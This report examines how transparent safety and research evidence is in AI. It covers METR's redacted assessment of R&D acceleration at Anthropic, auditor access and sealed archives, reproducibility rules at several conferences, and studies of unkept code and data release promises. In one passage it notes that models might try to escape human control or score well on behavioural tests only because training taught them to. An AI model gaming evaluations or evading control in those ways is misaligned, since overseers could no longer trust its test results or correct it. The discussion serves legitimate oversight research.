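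METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. So a safety verdict can be right even when the published case for it is inadequate, and a reader who checks only the verdict would miss the problem. A table of anonymous survey answers would have let any careful reader spot the miscount.

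A public report can also differ from a private one without being clearly wrong. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

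The wording mattered because the report was about whether Anthropic was approaching a risk level named in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known that the evidence was so close.

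### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR published the review alongside a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This speed-up matters to governments because a company whose models help build their successors may leave regulators little time to react. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how the study worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

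Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can follow the part of the argument that uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore consistent with anything from almost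 no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the rate.

Some of the models on that index are unreleased. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes this explanation implausible. Outsiders cannot test those models, and METR did not ask to use them, working instead from records and interviews.

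METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to reveal whether Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, so it could publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

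Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, publicly gave the same reason and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

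Anthropic's reason for the redactions is more serious than commercial secrecy. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect the company's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which motive led to a given redaction.

The reason is also weaker when the reader is a legislature. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment on 27 November. White (2026) refused in the company's reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the material was so sensitive. She conceded that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess.

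The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. Byrne is right that publication and confidential access are separate questions. White's letter contains no separate reason for refusing confidential access, though Anthropic could argue that every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

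### Sealed archives, auditors and partial summaries

Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer could put the complete record of an evaluation in a sealed archive, including the questions, outputs, run logs, threshold and verdict rule. If the developer also published the archive's hash, a regulator or court that later opened the archive could verify that they had the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision, even if the model no longer existed.

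An archive is useful only if somebody can open it, so the company should agree in advance who may do so and when. It could be opened after an accident, or once its commercial secrets are out of date, although instructions for making a weapon would have to stay sealed. The company also chooses what goes in, and nobody could tell from a hash that an embarrassing run had been left out. An outside observer could reduce this problem by checking the archive against the run logs on the day it is sealed.

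Storage is also difficult, because a company can delete an archive it keeps itself, and an outside custodian is an attractive target for hackers. In an August 2026 post about its security, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March, then probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

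Auditor access lets someone examine the evidence while it can still affect a decision. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, but that evaluators can examine this material and publish their reasoning. It wants the evaluators to be expert and independent, and to hold no shares in the company. Without such access, nobody outside the company could have found the difference between the public and private August reports.

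Auditors who rely on a company's goodwill are not fully independent, however careful they are. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. A legal right of access would let auditors insist on finishing such a check. Until they have one, they should list the checks they planned but could not complete.

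Auditors with wider access may also have to leave more out of what they publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from their review. The METR team that spent eleven weeks inside the company could not publish most of its best evidence. Two reviews of one company don't establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern when an auditor sees more secrets.

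Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She worries that talk of auditing and verification is premature. Financial auditors can check accounts against established rules, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company may report good scores on behavioural tests only because training taught its model to do well on such tests. Her objection is persuasive because it applies even to an honest auditor with full access. Without agreed methods, an audit is an informed opinion, and other researchers cannot improve on the method if they cannot see the evidence.

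A summary is more useful to the public if it states what it leaves out. METR had been developing this practice before its November assessment. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers could compare the redacted and unredacted drafts. In its later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence, but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reviewer who sees both versions could usefully judge that, since nobody else can.

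METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe clearly, because describing a redaction may reveal what it hides. Readers also cannot judge from a precise description how much the hidden evidence matters. Evaluators could address this by giving two estimates for each conclusion, one from the public evidence alone and one from everything they saw. METR's assessment comes close to this for the speed of progress, where the index gives 1.9 and the team's overall judgement is about 2, so the hidden evidence seems to have changed that estimate very little. There is no public-only estimate for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, so readers cannot tell how much that figure depends on evidence they cannot see.

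## What conferences and journals ask authors to declare

METR could see Anthropic's evidence only with the company's permission. Conferences and journals have more power over the people they publish, since they can reject a paper whose authors don't share enough. Some require authors to submit working code and data with the paper, while others only recommend a paragraph about reproducibility.

### Code in the NeurIPS evaluations track

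The NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets Track requires authors to submit code with their paper if their main contribution is something executable that other people will reuse, such as a benchmark suite, an evaluation environment, a data generator or a software tool. Reviewers cannot assess claims about such things without inspecting how they work. Authors enter a link to the code in its own field of the submission form and should not attach the code as supplementary material, which reviewers are free to ignore. The code must run, be documented and be anonymised. In 2026 the final code was due by 6 May, the same day as the paper.

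Authors with another kind of contribution, such as an audit or a statistical method, may leave out the code but must explain why in a "code submission justification". NeurIPS tells reviewers to judge whether they can assess the paper's claims without the code, and they may reject the paper if they can't. An audit that lists 60 faulty questions with the reason for each could probably pass this test. A paper that uses simulations to argue that a new formula gives better error bars probably could not, because readers couldn't check the simulation for mistakes. Saying that the code still needs tidying would not help in either case.

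NeurIPS gives authors and reviewers different instructions about code for new benchmarks. In the call for papers, it requires code for certain contributions, including benchmark suites, with no exceptions, and warns that breaking the rules on access justifies desk rejection (rejection without review). In its reviewer guidelines, it only "strongly encourages" code for benchmarks and asks reviewers to consider the authors' explanation if the code is missing. The guidelines are stricter about tools but still allow an exception that is not in the call: "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided."

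The reviewer guidelines may use softer wording because their benchmark category also covers analyses of old benchmarks, which may involve no new software, but they don't separate the two cases. For a new benchmark, it is safer to follow the call for papers, because the organisers can reject a paper before a lenient reviewer sees it. Reviewers also have to consider whether another team could rerun the benchmark, which is hard without the harness.

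Checking the code is mostly up to the reviewers. NeurIPS asks them to verify that they can access and run it, and recommends running it only in an isolated environment because it could be malicious. It also bars reviewers in this track from using language models or AI agents, so they have to check the code by hand. A reviewer assigned several papers will probably open the link and read the instructions but not run a whole evaluation.

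### Describing and publishing a dataset

Authors who introduce a dataset also submit a Croissant file, a machine-readable description of the dataset. Its core fields, which let software load the data, include the dataset's name, web address and licence, the files it consists of, and the columns in each table. NeurIPS prefers four hosting sites that generate these fields automatically: Harvard Dataverse, Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML. Authors who use another site have to create the file themselves.

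Authors have to add eight "responsible AI" fields wherever they host the data. For the invented test of 400 legal questions, the fields might contain the following.

| Field | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Limitations | English contract law only; unsuitable for deciding whether a model can advise clients |
| Biases | Most questions come from exams, so unusual disputes are over-represented |
| Personal or sensitive information | 35 questions come from real cases; names removed |
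| Use cases | Measures knowledge of legal rules, as a comparison with practising lawyers supports; untested as a measure of drafting skill |
| Social impact | A high score could encourage people to rely on a model instead of a lawyer |
| Synthetic data | None |
| Source datasets | Web addresses of the exam papers and judgments |
| Provenance | Who wrote and checked the answers, their instructions and how often they agreed |

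The entry on use cases is the most demanding, because authors must state what real-world concept the data measure and give evidence for that claim. A person has to judge whether the evidence is sound, because software can only check that the field contains text.

NeurIPS provides a free online tool for checking the file. After the 2026 deadline, the organisers ran their own checks and desk-rejected papers that clearly had no valid file. They gave reviewers of the remaining papers an automated report on whether the link worked and which fields were present. Authors could correct a small formatting error or an unclear sentence during the discussion with reviewers, but blank or placeholder text could still lead to desk rejection.

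Reviewers must be able to get the data without a personal request to the lead researcher, apart from the exception for gated access described earlier. Authors who are not ready to publish can send reviewers a private preview link, which Harvard Dataverse and Kaggle offer. If the dataset is larger than 4 gigabytes, authors must add a small sample and explain how they chose it. A paper with no new data, such as an audit of a public benchmark, does not need a Croissant file.

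NeurIPS also limits what authors can change after submission. It may remove a paper if changes to the dataset invalidate the reviews. This prevents authors from showing reviewers one dataset and publishing another, but it puts honest authors in a difficult position if they find a wrong answer in their answer key after submitting. The safest course is probably to tell the area chair, who oversees the reviewers, and publish the correction as a separate version.

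NeurIPS may remove a paper from the conference and its proceedings if its dataset is still private at the camera-ready deadline in November. Code must be public by the same date, but NeurIPS doesn't list this penalty for missing code.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Every NeurIPS paper includes a checklist of 16 questions on topics such as limitations, error bars, licences and the treatment of human participants. Authors answer yes, no or N/A to each and add a justification of one or two sentences. The justification for a "yes" should point to the relevant section of the paper. NeurIPS desk-rejects papers without a checklist and publishes the final answers with accepted papers, so readers can compare them with what the authors did.

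Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason, for example that error bars would have taken too much computing. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. In the main track, authors can also justify a "no" to the question about open access to data and code, unless the code is central to the contribution, "e.g., for a new open-source benchmark". But NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavourably on the separate question of whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. Authors can therefore keep their code private but have to offer some other way to reproduce the work, such as detailed instructions or access to a hosted model.

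"N/A" is less informative because NeurIPS lets it mean either "not applicable" or "not available". If the answer to the question on error bars is "N/A", a reader needs the justification to tell whether error bars did not apply or the authors did not calculate them.

The checklist fits papers about training models better than papers about testing them. Authors have to describe how they chose the training settings and what chips and memory they used. No question is specifically about the date of a run, the company serving a model, failed requests or the grader's version, although NeurIPS asks authors to state the version of any existing code, data or model they use. The question about reproducing the main results covers all of this in principle, but authors have to work out for themselves what another team would need. They could sincerely answer "yes" to every question and still omit half of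 the run record shown earlier.

The question on error bars is more useful for evaluations. Authors should state what kind of variation the bars capture, such as repeated runs on the same questions or a fresh sample of questions. In the earlier rerun example, whether the drop in score was significant depended on which kind of variation was used.

### Statements, checklists and appendices elsewhere

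ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has no reproducibility checklist. For its 2027 meeting, it strongly encourages authors, but does not require them, to add a paragraph that points to the parts of the paper, appendix and code that would help someone reproduce the work. This reproducibility statement does not count towards the page limit. ICLR does require authors to include a statement about their use of AI.

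Gundersen, Helmert and Hoos (2024), in *Improving Reproducibility in AI Research*, argue that a checklist is better than a free-form statement. They accept that a statement lets authors emphasise what matters most for their work. But authors may leave out something important, and each reviewer has to decide what is good enough. A checklist gives everyone the same expectations, and organisers can revise it when they find a gap. Their argument is convincing for information that every paper needs. A statement still has the advantage for evaluations, since authors can use it to report what the standard questions miss. The warning about provider updates in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, for instance, was part of a reproducibility statement.

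Gundersen and colleagues were announcing a new policy at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), which has four parts:

- Authors complete a reproducibility checklist. They need not satisfy every item, but the article should make clear why they cannot share code or data.
- JAIR encourages structured abstracts, with separate parts for the background, objectives, methods, results and conclusions.
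- Articles that meet certain standards of openness receive badges.
- Anyone without a conflict of interest can submit a reproducibility report, a paper whose only purpose is to reproduce a JAIR article.

The reports are the most unusual part, because they give researchers a publication for work that usually earns them little credit. The original authors get four weeks to respond, and JAIR publishes the response beside the report. It also links the report to the original article, so readers of the article will learn that somebody failed to reproduce it. But the scheme covers only JAIR's own articles, so someone who reruns a benchmark from NeurIPS would have to publish the result elsewhere.

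The main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, share ACL Rolling Review, a review system run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Its checklist has 18 questions, mostly about whether the paper includes particular information. Authors who answer "yes" name the relevant section, and those who answer "no" give a reason or add the missing information. ACL Rolling Review does not treat a "no" as grounds for rejection, but it rejects papers without review if their authors systematically leave out the sections and reasons.

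Several of the ACL questions suit evaluations well. Authors should say whether a score comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs, state which version of a scoring package they used, and report the full instructions they gave to annotators. But none of the 18 questions is about whether the authors will release their code. NAACL's older *Reproducibility Checklist*, written for a 2021 NLP conference, included links to downloadable code and data. The current checklist covers how authors describe, license and document what they used or made, so a paper can do well on it without releasing anything.

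AAAI, a general AI conference, has the firmest rule about promises to release material later. For its February 2027 meeting, reviewers must not count a promise to release material after acceptance as evidence, and should assume that the material will never appear. AAAI also requires a checklist and tells reviewers to consider reproducibility in their decisions. Authors had three extra days after the paper deadline to submit their code.

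This rule corrects a weakness in the previous meeting's checklist, in which AAAI (2025) asked separately whether the source code was in an appendix and whether the authors would make it public on publication. An author could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, and so get some credit for code that no reviewer had seen. Other questions on that checklist suit evaluations well, including how many runs each result is based on and whether the authors used an appropriate statistical test.

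USENIX Security is a computer security conference whose topics include attacks on AI models. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for its August 2027 meeting, requires an "Open Science" appendix in which authors list their artefacts and explain how to get them, or why they cannot provide them. Authors have three days after submitting the paper to remove identifying details and upload the files. After that, nobody may change the files.

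USENIX accepts that some artefacts must stay private because of licences, the risk of misuse or possible harm to people in a study, but still wants authors to show them to reviewers if they can. This is sensible for evaluations with hazardous questions, since reviewers can at least check that the questions make sense. Authors must make everything else public before the acceptance becomes final, and the artefact evaluation committee checks that they have.

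USENIX Security's 2027 call is less strict than its earlier rules. It encourages release "to the extent possible", but acceptance still depends on releasing anything that can be public. The earlier *Ethics and open science policy* describes sharing as mandatory and allows immediate rejection, even of papers the conference has conditionally accepted. For 2026, USENIX also had the committee check that the public artefacts matched the ones authors had originally submitted.

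These rules would lead to different results for the same paper if, for example, a team submitted a new benchmark without its harness and wrote that it would release the code after acceptance.

| Venue | Likely consequence |
| --- | --- |
| NeurIPS, evaluations track | The organisers could reject the paper without review |
| NeurIPS, main track | Reviewers could reject it, because the code is central to the contribution |
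| AAAI | Reviewers would assume that the code will never appear |
| USENIX | The team would have to explain why reviewers cannot see the code |
| JAIR | The article would have to explain why the code is missing |
| ICLR | Reviewers would decide for themselves how much it matters |
| ACL Rolling Review | No checklist question would bring up the missing code |

### Evidence from NeurIPS 2019

The best-known attempt to find out whether reporting rules change what authors do took place at NeurIPS 2019. The organisers introduced a checklist, a policy on code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers. NeurIPS expected code only for accepted papers, by the camera-ready deadline, and did not make it compulsory.

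Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe the objections they heard and answer them. Some researchers had confidential data or proprietary software. Pineau and colleagues replied that authors with confidential data can add results on a public dataset. To the objection that few reviewers had the resources to repeat a very large experiment, they replied that other teams had reproduced even some very large systems within months. Others pointed out that rerunning faulty code only repeats its mistakes. Pineau and colleagues agreed that shared code may contain errors, but argued that people can find them more easily when they have the code.

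They also found that many industry authors who left code out of their initial submission provided it by the camera-ready deadline. Commercial secrecy was therefore less of an obstacle than the objections suggested, at least for accepted papers. This also suggests that the current rule for benchmarks, which requires code at submission, is considerably more demanding for companies than the 2019 policy was.

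According to Gundersen and colleagues, the share of papers with code rose from less than 50% in 2018 to nearly 75% in 2019. Submissions also rose by 40%, which they take to mean that the extra work did not deter authors. These figures are encouraging but cannot isolate the effect of the checklist, because the code policy began in the same year, ICML introduced one too, and sharing was already becoming more common. Machine learning was growing so quickly that submissions would probably have risen anyway.

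Reviewers reported 5,298 cases in which authors had provided code. They looked at it in 2,255 of these (43%) and found it useful in 1,315, more than half of the cases in which they looked. In another 3,881 cases, there was no code and the reviewer would have liked some. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

Papers with code also received higher scores from reviewers, but the code may not be the reason. Careful researchers are probably more likely both to do good work and to have code ready on time.

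### What the NLP answers show

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) examined 10,405 anonymous sets of answers to the checklist that NLP conferences introduced in 2020. It found that authors reported several items, including training settings and summary statistics, more often after the checklist began. This is the most direct evidence that a checklist can change what AI researchers write. But the data are authors' own answers, so part of the increase may come from authors ticking items they had not fully reported.

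The study also compared the answers with reviewers' decisions. The acceptance rate was 0.9% above average for a "yes", 0.7% below for a "no" and 1.1% below for "N/A". From these small differences, the study concludes that reviewers seem to judge the content of a paper more than its checklist. An author would therefore gain very little from a false "yes", and an honest "no" does little harm to a paper's chances, as the conferences promise.

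Only 46% of submissions claimed to make their code open. Reviewers gave those submissions reproducibility ratings that were 8% higher, the largest difference for any item. The study recommended letting authors submit code and appendices a week after the paper, so that they can prepare the files after finishing the experiments. AAAI and USENIX now allow three days, while the NeurIPS evaluations track allows no extra time.

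### Ticking boxes that nobody verifies

One objection to these checklists is that authors can tick "yes" to everything and nobody will check. Checklists work well in aviation and surgery, where a team goes through the list together at the moment when a mistake would matter. Authors often complete theirs alone, hours before a deadline, after the experiments are over. Several of the questions, such as whether the paper contains "sufficient" detail, are also vague enough that an optimistic author can answer "yes".

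The 2019 data partly support the objection. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their initial submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, although one reviewer's confirmation was enough. That means that in about 11% of all submissions, authors said they had provided code but no reviewer confirmed it. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, so the share of wrong answers could be lower. But a confirmation meant only that code was there. The code might not have worked, and people who audit code sometimes find that it contradicts the paper.

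Defenders of checklists can reply that checklists mainly serve as reminders. Most authors who omit the number of runs have probably forgotten it, and a question is enough to make them add it. Research cited by Pineau and colleagues offers some support, having found that CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials, made reporting more complete. ACL Rolling Review advises authors to read its checklist while they can still change the experiment, which for an evaluation means before the first run.

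The reply holds for honest authors, but it does not justify treating a "yes" as evidence unless someone checks the paper. Asking authors to name the relevant section makes checking much quicker, because a reviewer who doubts an answer can go straight to it.

Language models could do some of the checking. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 119 "yes" answers from the checklists of 15 NeurIPS papers. A graduate student had first judged whether each answer was true, and rechecked the paper whenever that judgement differed from the authors' answer. GPT-4 judged 86.6% of the answers correctly, but if nearly all of them were true, accepting every "yes" would have been at least as accurate. The share of false answers that GPT-4 caught would be a more useful measure.

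NeurIPS tried a similar idea in 2024, with authors as the users. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an assistant that compared a paper with its checklist answers and suggested improvements before submission. Authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey, more than 70% found the assistant useful and 70% planned to revise their paper or their answers. Of the 52 problems reported, 20 were inaccurate comments and 14 were excessive strictness. Volunteers were probably more interested in such a tool than most authors. Plans to revise are also weaker evidence of usefulness than actual revisions, although some authors did make substantial changes in response.

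The assistant was easy to deceive, and rated answers more highly when the researchers gave it invented justifications. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but any system that reads only the paper and the checklist cannot check what is in the authors' files. Such a system can help authors find their own omissions, but a conference could not rely on it to detect deliberate ones.

Software can verify simpler facts, as NeurIPS does when it tests whether a dataset's link works. For claims that need judgement, a conference could have people check a random sample of "yes" answers and publish the error rate. If they checked 200 answers and found 20 to be false, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points (√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) ≈ 0.021). Readers would know roughly how far to trust the unchecked answers, and authors would know that somebody might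 check theirs.

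## How promised releases fail to arrive

Authors who have no files ready at submission often make a release promise, a statement in the paper that an artefact will become available later, such as "we will publish our code upon acceptance". Reviewers cannot test such a promise, and after publication it is mostly readers who find out whether the authors kept it.

### What readers find

Some failures are obvious as soon as a reader opens the paper, while others come to light only after days of work.

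| What the reader finds | What may have happened |
| --- | --- |
| No link | The authors forgot, or published the files without updating the paper |
| A dead link | The address has a typing error, or the repository is still private |
| A repository with only a README | The authors needed an address to print in the paper and never came back |
| A note that reads "code coming soon" | The authors meant to tidy the code but started another project |
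| Code for some of the results | The authors left out a comparison or a preparation step |
| Code without the data or model weights | A licence or an employer forbids their release |
| Files that have disappeared | Someone deleted the repository, or the site that hosted it closed |
| "Available on request", but no reply | The contact has moved, or never had the files |

Partial releases probably waste the most time, because a reader may notice what is missing only after installing everything else. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of research on using language models to describe code, describes a team that released scripts and datasets but not the preprocessing steps or the outputs of the systems it used for comparison. The equivalent in an evaluation paper would be a release with the questions and harness but no item-level outputs.

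A link can also lead to the wrong files or expire. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, looked for the artefacts of 104 papers that use language models or agents to validate software vulnerabilities, and could reach them for 59 (57%). One anonymous repository was a copy of another project's benchmark. Two more worked when Chen first checked them but had expired before the download. Both were on a service that hosts files under temporary anonymous links during review, so leaving a review link in the final paper can break a release.

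Some incomplete releases are completed later, so any count of missing artefacts depends on when it was made. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), a study of tools that recognise AI-made images, found that some authors first released partial code and completed it after readers asked.

### Code at five conferences

The largest recent count comes from Hicsonmez and colleagues, who used it to support their proposal for checking logs and metrics. They downloaded 55,377 papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. They extracted the web addresses from each paper and used a small language model to choose the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code. Software then tried to copy the repository, following links from project pages where necessary. The same language model read the repository's files and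 recorded whether they included training code, test code and model weights.

They adjusted the model's instructions until its answers matched human judgement on 100 papers. They describe the remaining errors as marginal, with a slight tendency to overstate how much code is available. But a model usually does better on the papers used to adjust its instructions than on new ones, so the error rate on other papers may be higher.

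NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers for its main track in 2025. The software copied repositories for 2,999 of them (57%), and the model found training or test code in 2,608 (49% of all accepted papers). The other 391 repositories contained neither. Only 882 of the accepted papers (17%) came with model weights, although an evaluation paper that trains nothing has no weights to release. Across the study, some repositories held only a short README.

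The figure of 2,608 looks too high. The model found training code in 1,927 repositories and test code in 2,079, so for 2,608 to have at least one kind, more than 1,200 must have only one. At each of the other four conferences that year, the number with at least one kind was only 3% to 8% above the larger of the two counts, compared with 25% at NeurIPS. If the NeurIPS number were also 8% above, about 2,250 papers would have had code, or 43%. Hicsonmez and colleagues do not explain the difference.

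They also report a marked decline in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025. The trend is more mixed when measured as the share of accepted papers with training or test code.

| Conference | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVPR | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 46.2% | 44.1% |
| ICCV (every two years) | 42.1% | – | 47.9% | – | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 47.7% | 52.2% | 52.0% | 52.2% | 51.3% |
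| ICML | 31.3% | 40.1% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| NeurIPS | 38.4% | 38.2% | 46.3% | 50.9% | 49.3% |

Only ICCV fell markedly, by about 7 percentage points. CVPR, ICLR and NeurIPS fell by one or two points, and ICML rose slightly. A small change in the language model's error rate from one year to the next could produce differences of a point or two. The newest papers also had the least time to fill their repositories. The study's citation counts date from January 2026. If the team copied the repositories at about the same time, NeurIPS authors had had only a few weeks since their December conference.

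The share of papers with training code fell at all five conferences, by about 11 points at ICCV and NeurIPS but by less than one point at ICML. If the true combined figure for NeurIPS is nearer 43%, code sharing there fell by about 8 points. Overall, sharing appears to have stopped growing at most of these conferences, with roughly half the papers still lacking usable code.

### Why detected links are not promises

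For NeurIPS 2025, the language model identified a code link in 5,066 papers, and the software failed to copy 2,067 (41%) of these repositories. Some of these failures may not be broken promises, because the model chose from the addresses in each paper and sometimes chose a link to somebody else's tool. Hicsonmez and colleagues think most of the failures were unreachable code links, but they do not give a separate count.

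The number of NeurIPS papers without any web address fell from 684 in 2023 to two in 2024. This is more likely because papers now include the NeurIPS checklist, whose instructions contain web addresses, than because authors suddenly changed their habits. The count also misses promises made without a link, such as a statement that code will be released later. Because the count can err in both directions, the study cannot show how many authors promised code and failed to deliver it.

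Other ways of counting give very different results. *Paper2Code* (2025), which presents a system for writing code from papers, searched abstracts for GitHub addresses and estimated that only 19.5% of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 had released code. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched whole papers, and their tables give 49% for the same three conferences.

Authors' own answers about whether they link to code are not reliable. In the data behind *Reproducibility in NLP*, authors claimed to link to code for 47.5% of accepted papers. If false claims were as common as at NeurIPS 2019, the true figure would be an estimated 32.8%. Some authors may have counted a promise to release code as a link.

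### Empty repositories in medical imaging

In *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues (2022) checked by hand all 316 full papers from the first five years of MIDL, a specialist conference. They found 163 repositories, 13 of which (8%) were empty or had broken links. They also often found promises to release code at the time of publication, and concluded that many of these were not kept.

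About a month before the 2022 conference, nine of that year's repositories were empty. Simkó and colleagues checked again a month after the conference and found changes in four of them. They do not describe the changes, so some of the four may still have lacked working code. Nine repositories are too few to estimate a general rate, but the result suggests that some late releases do arrive and that many authors have not released their code even by the time of the conference.

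The share of MIDL papers with a repository rose from 30% in 2018 to 75% in 2022, but the quality of the repositories did not improve. Only about two-fifths of them, or a fifth of all papers, had the minimum needed to train a similar model, which Simkó and colleagues defined as public data, a list of dependencies and training code. They attribute the contrast to the submission process, in which the form had a field for a link but nobody reviewed what it led to.

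### Data "available on request"

For *Data is not available upon request* (2025), Ian Hussey, a psychologist at the University of Bern, asked for the data behind 52 recent articles that used a particular psychological test. In 18 of them, the authors had stated that data were available on request, but only three of these teams (17%) sent any. Among the 31 articles with no statement about data, eight teams (26%) sent some. The difference could easily be due to chance, but authors who promised data were clearly not much more likely to share it. Hussey had criticised research based on this test, which may have made some authors less willing to help.

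Larger studies have found the same pattern. Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023), in *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, wrote to authors in leading journals under the names of invented students about to start a PhD. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, surveyed authors in 333 open-access journals who had said they would share their data. *Data sharing statements* covers clinical researchers.

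| Study | Requests | Replied | Shared data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acciai and colleagues | 1,634 | 54% | 14%, including those who were only willing to |
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14% | 7% |
| *Data sharing statements* | 419 | 33% | 10%, including those who were only willing to |

These rates may be somewhat low. Acciai and colleagues stopped collecting replies after three weeks, and authors might respond more readily to an established colleague than to an unknown student. In the clinical study, another 49 researchers agreed to share if the person asking met certain conditions. Much of the research involved patients or other participants, whose privacy the authors had to protect. Model outputs from evaluations usually raise fewer privacy problems, so AI researchers might share more often.

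Offering files on request also lets authors decide who gets them. Acciai and colleagues found that authors who opened an email from a student at an American university were about 7 percentage points less likely to reply if the student's name sounded Chinese. They found no clear difference in willingness to share in that comparison, but a public file would have avoided the unequal reply rates.

### Links that stop working

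Released files may later become unavailable. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) checked the links to 1,487 artefacts from four leading software engineering conferences. Of the links in papers from 2017, 29.8% were dead, compared with 4.8% of those from 2022. A steady loss of about 6% of working links a year would produce this difference, although authors' move to more reliable sites may explain part of it.

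Only 6.4% of links to GitHub and 7.1% of links to archives such as Zenodo were dead, so links to other places, such as personal web pages and temporary file stores, were evidently much less reliable. The archive figure is surprisingly high for sites built to preserve files, though some of those links may never have worked.

Blum and Schenkel (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility*, found a lower rate in a larger collection. In December 2024, 3.2% of the 156,743 GitHub repositories they had listed for computer science papers no longer existed or were no longer public. Their list came from Papers with Code, a website that matched machine-learning papers with their code and went offline in mid-2025. According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), the website's closure caused a partly irrecoverable loss of benchmark tables and of links between papers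 and independent versions of their code.

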